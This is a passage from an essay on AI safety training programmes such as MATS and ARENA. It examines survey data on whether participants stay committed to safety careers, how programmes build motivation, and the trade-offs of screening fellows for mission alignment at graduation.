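| Speakers at a 2014 retreat | 24 | 6 | 4% |
| Others at the same retreat | 45 | 6 | 20% |
| People who answered a survey of the movement in 2014 | about 1,500 | 4 | 40% |
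| People whose career changes 80,000 Hours rated most highly | about 27 | 2 | 0% |

Todd concluded that about 10% of highly engaged people with friends and colleagues in the movement would become less involved over five years, compared with about 40% of those who had pledged to give a tenth of their income but had little other contact. He thought social integration was probably the most important factor and that the risk falls with time. If 10% leave in the first five years, 7% in the next five and 15% over the following twenty, the chance of staying for all thirty years is 0.90 × 0.93 × 0.85, or about 71%.

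The gap between 10% and 40% doesn't show that friends keep people committed, because organisers ask people to speak who are already deeply involved. By 2020, 20 of the 24 speakers were working at effective altruist organisations, so leaving the movement would have meant changing jobs. Todd also noted that most members were under 35 and that the movement hadn't yet been through a major scandal, which came when FTX collapsed in 2022.

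This definition of drop-out causes a larger problem for AI safety. Todd explained in the comments that he wouldn't count someone as a drop-out if they took a different job in order to do good, unless it seemed badly misguided. A researcher who joined a capabilities team believing that careful people should build the most advanced AI might therefore count as having stayed. The figures measure whether people stay attached to a movement and its aims, so drop-out rates could be low even if many people moved into work that an AI safety programme wanted to prevent.

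### Attempts to strengthen motivation

ARENA asked the 26 people who finished its summer 2026 bootcamp how confident they were that technical AI safety was the right career for them. The average rose from 7.4 out of 10 before the course to 8.7 on the last day, a larger rise than at the previous bootcamp. Without a comparison group, ARENA can't tell how much of the rise came from its teaching. Eight participants had already worked in AI safety or been on a fellowship, and six had accepted safety jobs before they arrived, so these participants had largely made up their minds.

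People may also grow more confident because they have discovered that they can do the work, even if their worry about AI hasn't changed. This confidence is still useful, since people who doubt their ability may give up a career they care about. But Savoie's acquaintances had been very confident too, so a high confidence score on the last day is weak evidence about the next five years.

One participant said the course's main benefit was that "it provided the structure and motivation" for them to finally study the material. ARENA considers providing this a major part of what it offers. A course can help people act on a goal they already have much more easily than it can give them a new one.

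Teaching the arguments for catastrophic risk is the most direct way to influence what fellows believe. One commenter suspected that fellows skip MATS's strategy workshops and reading groups because they are competing for funding to extend their stay, and attending does little for their chances. MATS replied that 75% of all fellows in its previous programme had received a six-month extension, so the pressure might not be large.

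If about 80% of applicants succeed, as MATS reports, and 75% of the whole cohort got the extension, then about 94% must have applied. Although most applicants succeeded, nearly everyone was competing, and a fellow with twelve weeks to impress a mentor may still prefer running another experiment to attending a discussion. MATS could test whether this competition explains the low attendance by holding the discussions after it has decided on extensions. If attendance stays low, fellows probably aren't interested.

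Being around others in the field may do more for motivation than teaching does. A respondent to MATS's 2024 survey said that they probably wouldn't be as committed to a career in AI safety without the connections they had made at MATS, because independent research is gruelling and lonely. Another expected that belonging to the community would lead them to direct big life decisions towards AI safety. But one alumnus left feeling that they had no place in the community, and said that this had slowed their interest and involvement.

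These accounts fit Todd's guess about social ties, but ties can also draw people towards work other than safety. A fellow whose new friends all join frontier companies has more reason to join one too. Who shares an office with fellows, and which alumni speak to them, may therefore matter as much as any reading list.

Much of the change in what people want may happen before they reach a fellowship. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds many of the programmes discussed here, including MATS, BlueDot and Constellation. In 2023 it asked people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, written by a member of its staff, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving funded. The most common answers were university groups, named by 25%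 of the 329 respondents, and 80,000 Hours, named by 20%. Only 2% named MATS, and 2% named BlueDot's online course.

MATS was much smaller in the years the survey covers, 2020 to 2022, which explains some of the gap. Coefficient Giving also found some respondents through the programmes themselves, and people may have thought of its grantees because it was asking. Even so, the order is plausible, because people usually join a university group before choosing a career, whereas they apply to MATS after choosing one.

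The career histories in the same essay follow this pattern. Marius Hobbhahn was given a book on superintelligent AI in his first week at university in 2015 and spent years preparing for safety work. He says that Apollo Research, the organisation he founded, wouldn't exist without MATS, but he had wanted to work on the problem long before. Nanda expected to go into finance. He changed his mind because of conversations with people in the field and a year of safety internships, which he did instead of taking a trading job he had nearly accepted. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, thinks he probably wouldn't have seriously considered a safety career without being around people at Harvard who planned one. The essay covers people chosen because their careers had gone well, so it can't show how often the same experiences fail to motivate others.

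### Filtering fellows as they graduate

The analysis of engagement signals mentions Chris Ackerman's memo for MATS on filtering fellows for AI safety commitment when they graduate. MATS also made the link between mission alignment and later results a separate item in its planning for the next cohort. Like any staged admission, a filter at graduation could use better evidence than an application form provides, but it would come after most of the teaching. By then, the programme could withhold only the extension, a reference, or help finding a job.

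Its accuracy would depend heavily on how many fellows are heading for capabilities work. If staff correctly flagged 60% of those fellows and wrongly flagged some of the others, the results for a cohort of 120 would be as follows.

| Fellows heading for capabilities work | Share of other fellows wrongly flagged | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 1 | 24 |
| 2% | 5% | 1 | 6 |
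| 10% | 20% | 7 | 22 |
| 10% | 5% | 7 | 5 |

If Kidd's figure of 2% is right, nearly everyone the filter flagged would be flagged by mistake. If the figure is nearer to 10%, the filter could be useful, but only if staff seldom made mistakes. The halo effect in mentors' ratings suggests that staff would often mistake a weak project for weak commitment.

The mistakes could also be harmful. A committed fellow who loses the extension may need a job quickly, and AI companies have many openings. If Todd is right that contact with like-minded people sustains commitment, cutting off fellows who seem to be wavering could cause some of the departures the filter was meant to predict.

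MATS could first try the filter without acting on it. Staff would record how likely they thought each fellow in a cohort was to move into capabilities work, without showing these estimates to mentors or referees. Two years later, MATS could compare the estimates with what the fellows were doing. With perhaps two to twelve such moves in a cohort, it would take several cohorts to learn whether the estimates were accurate.
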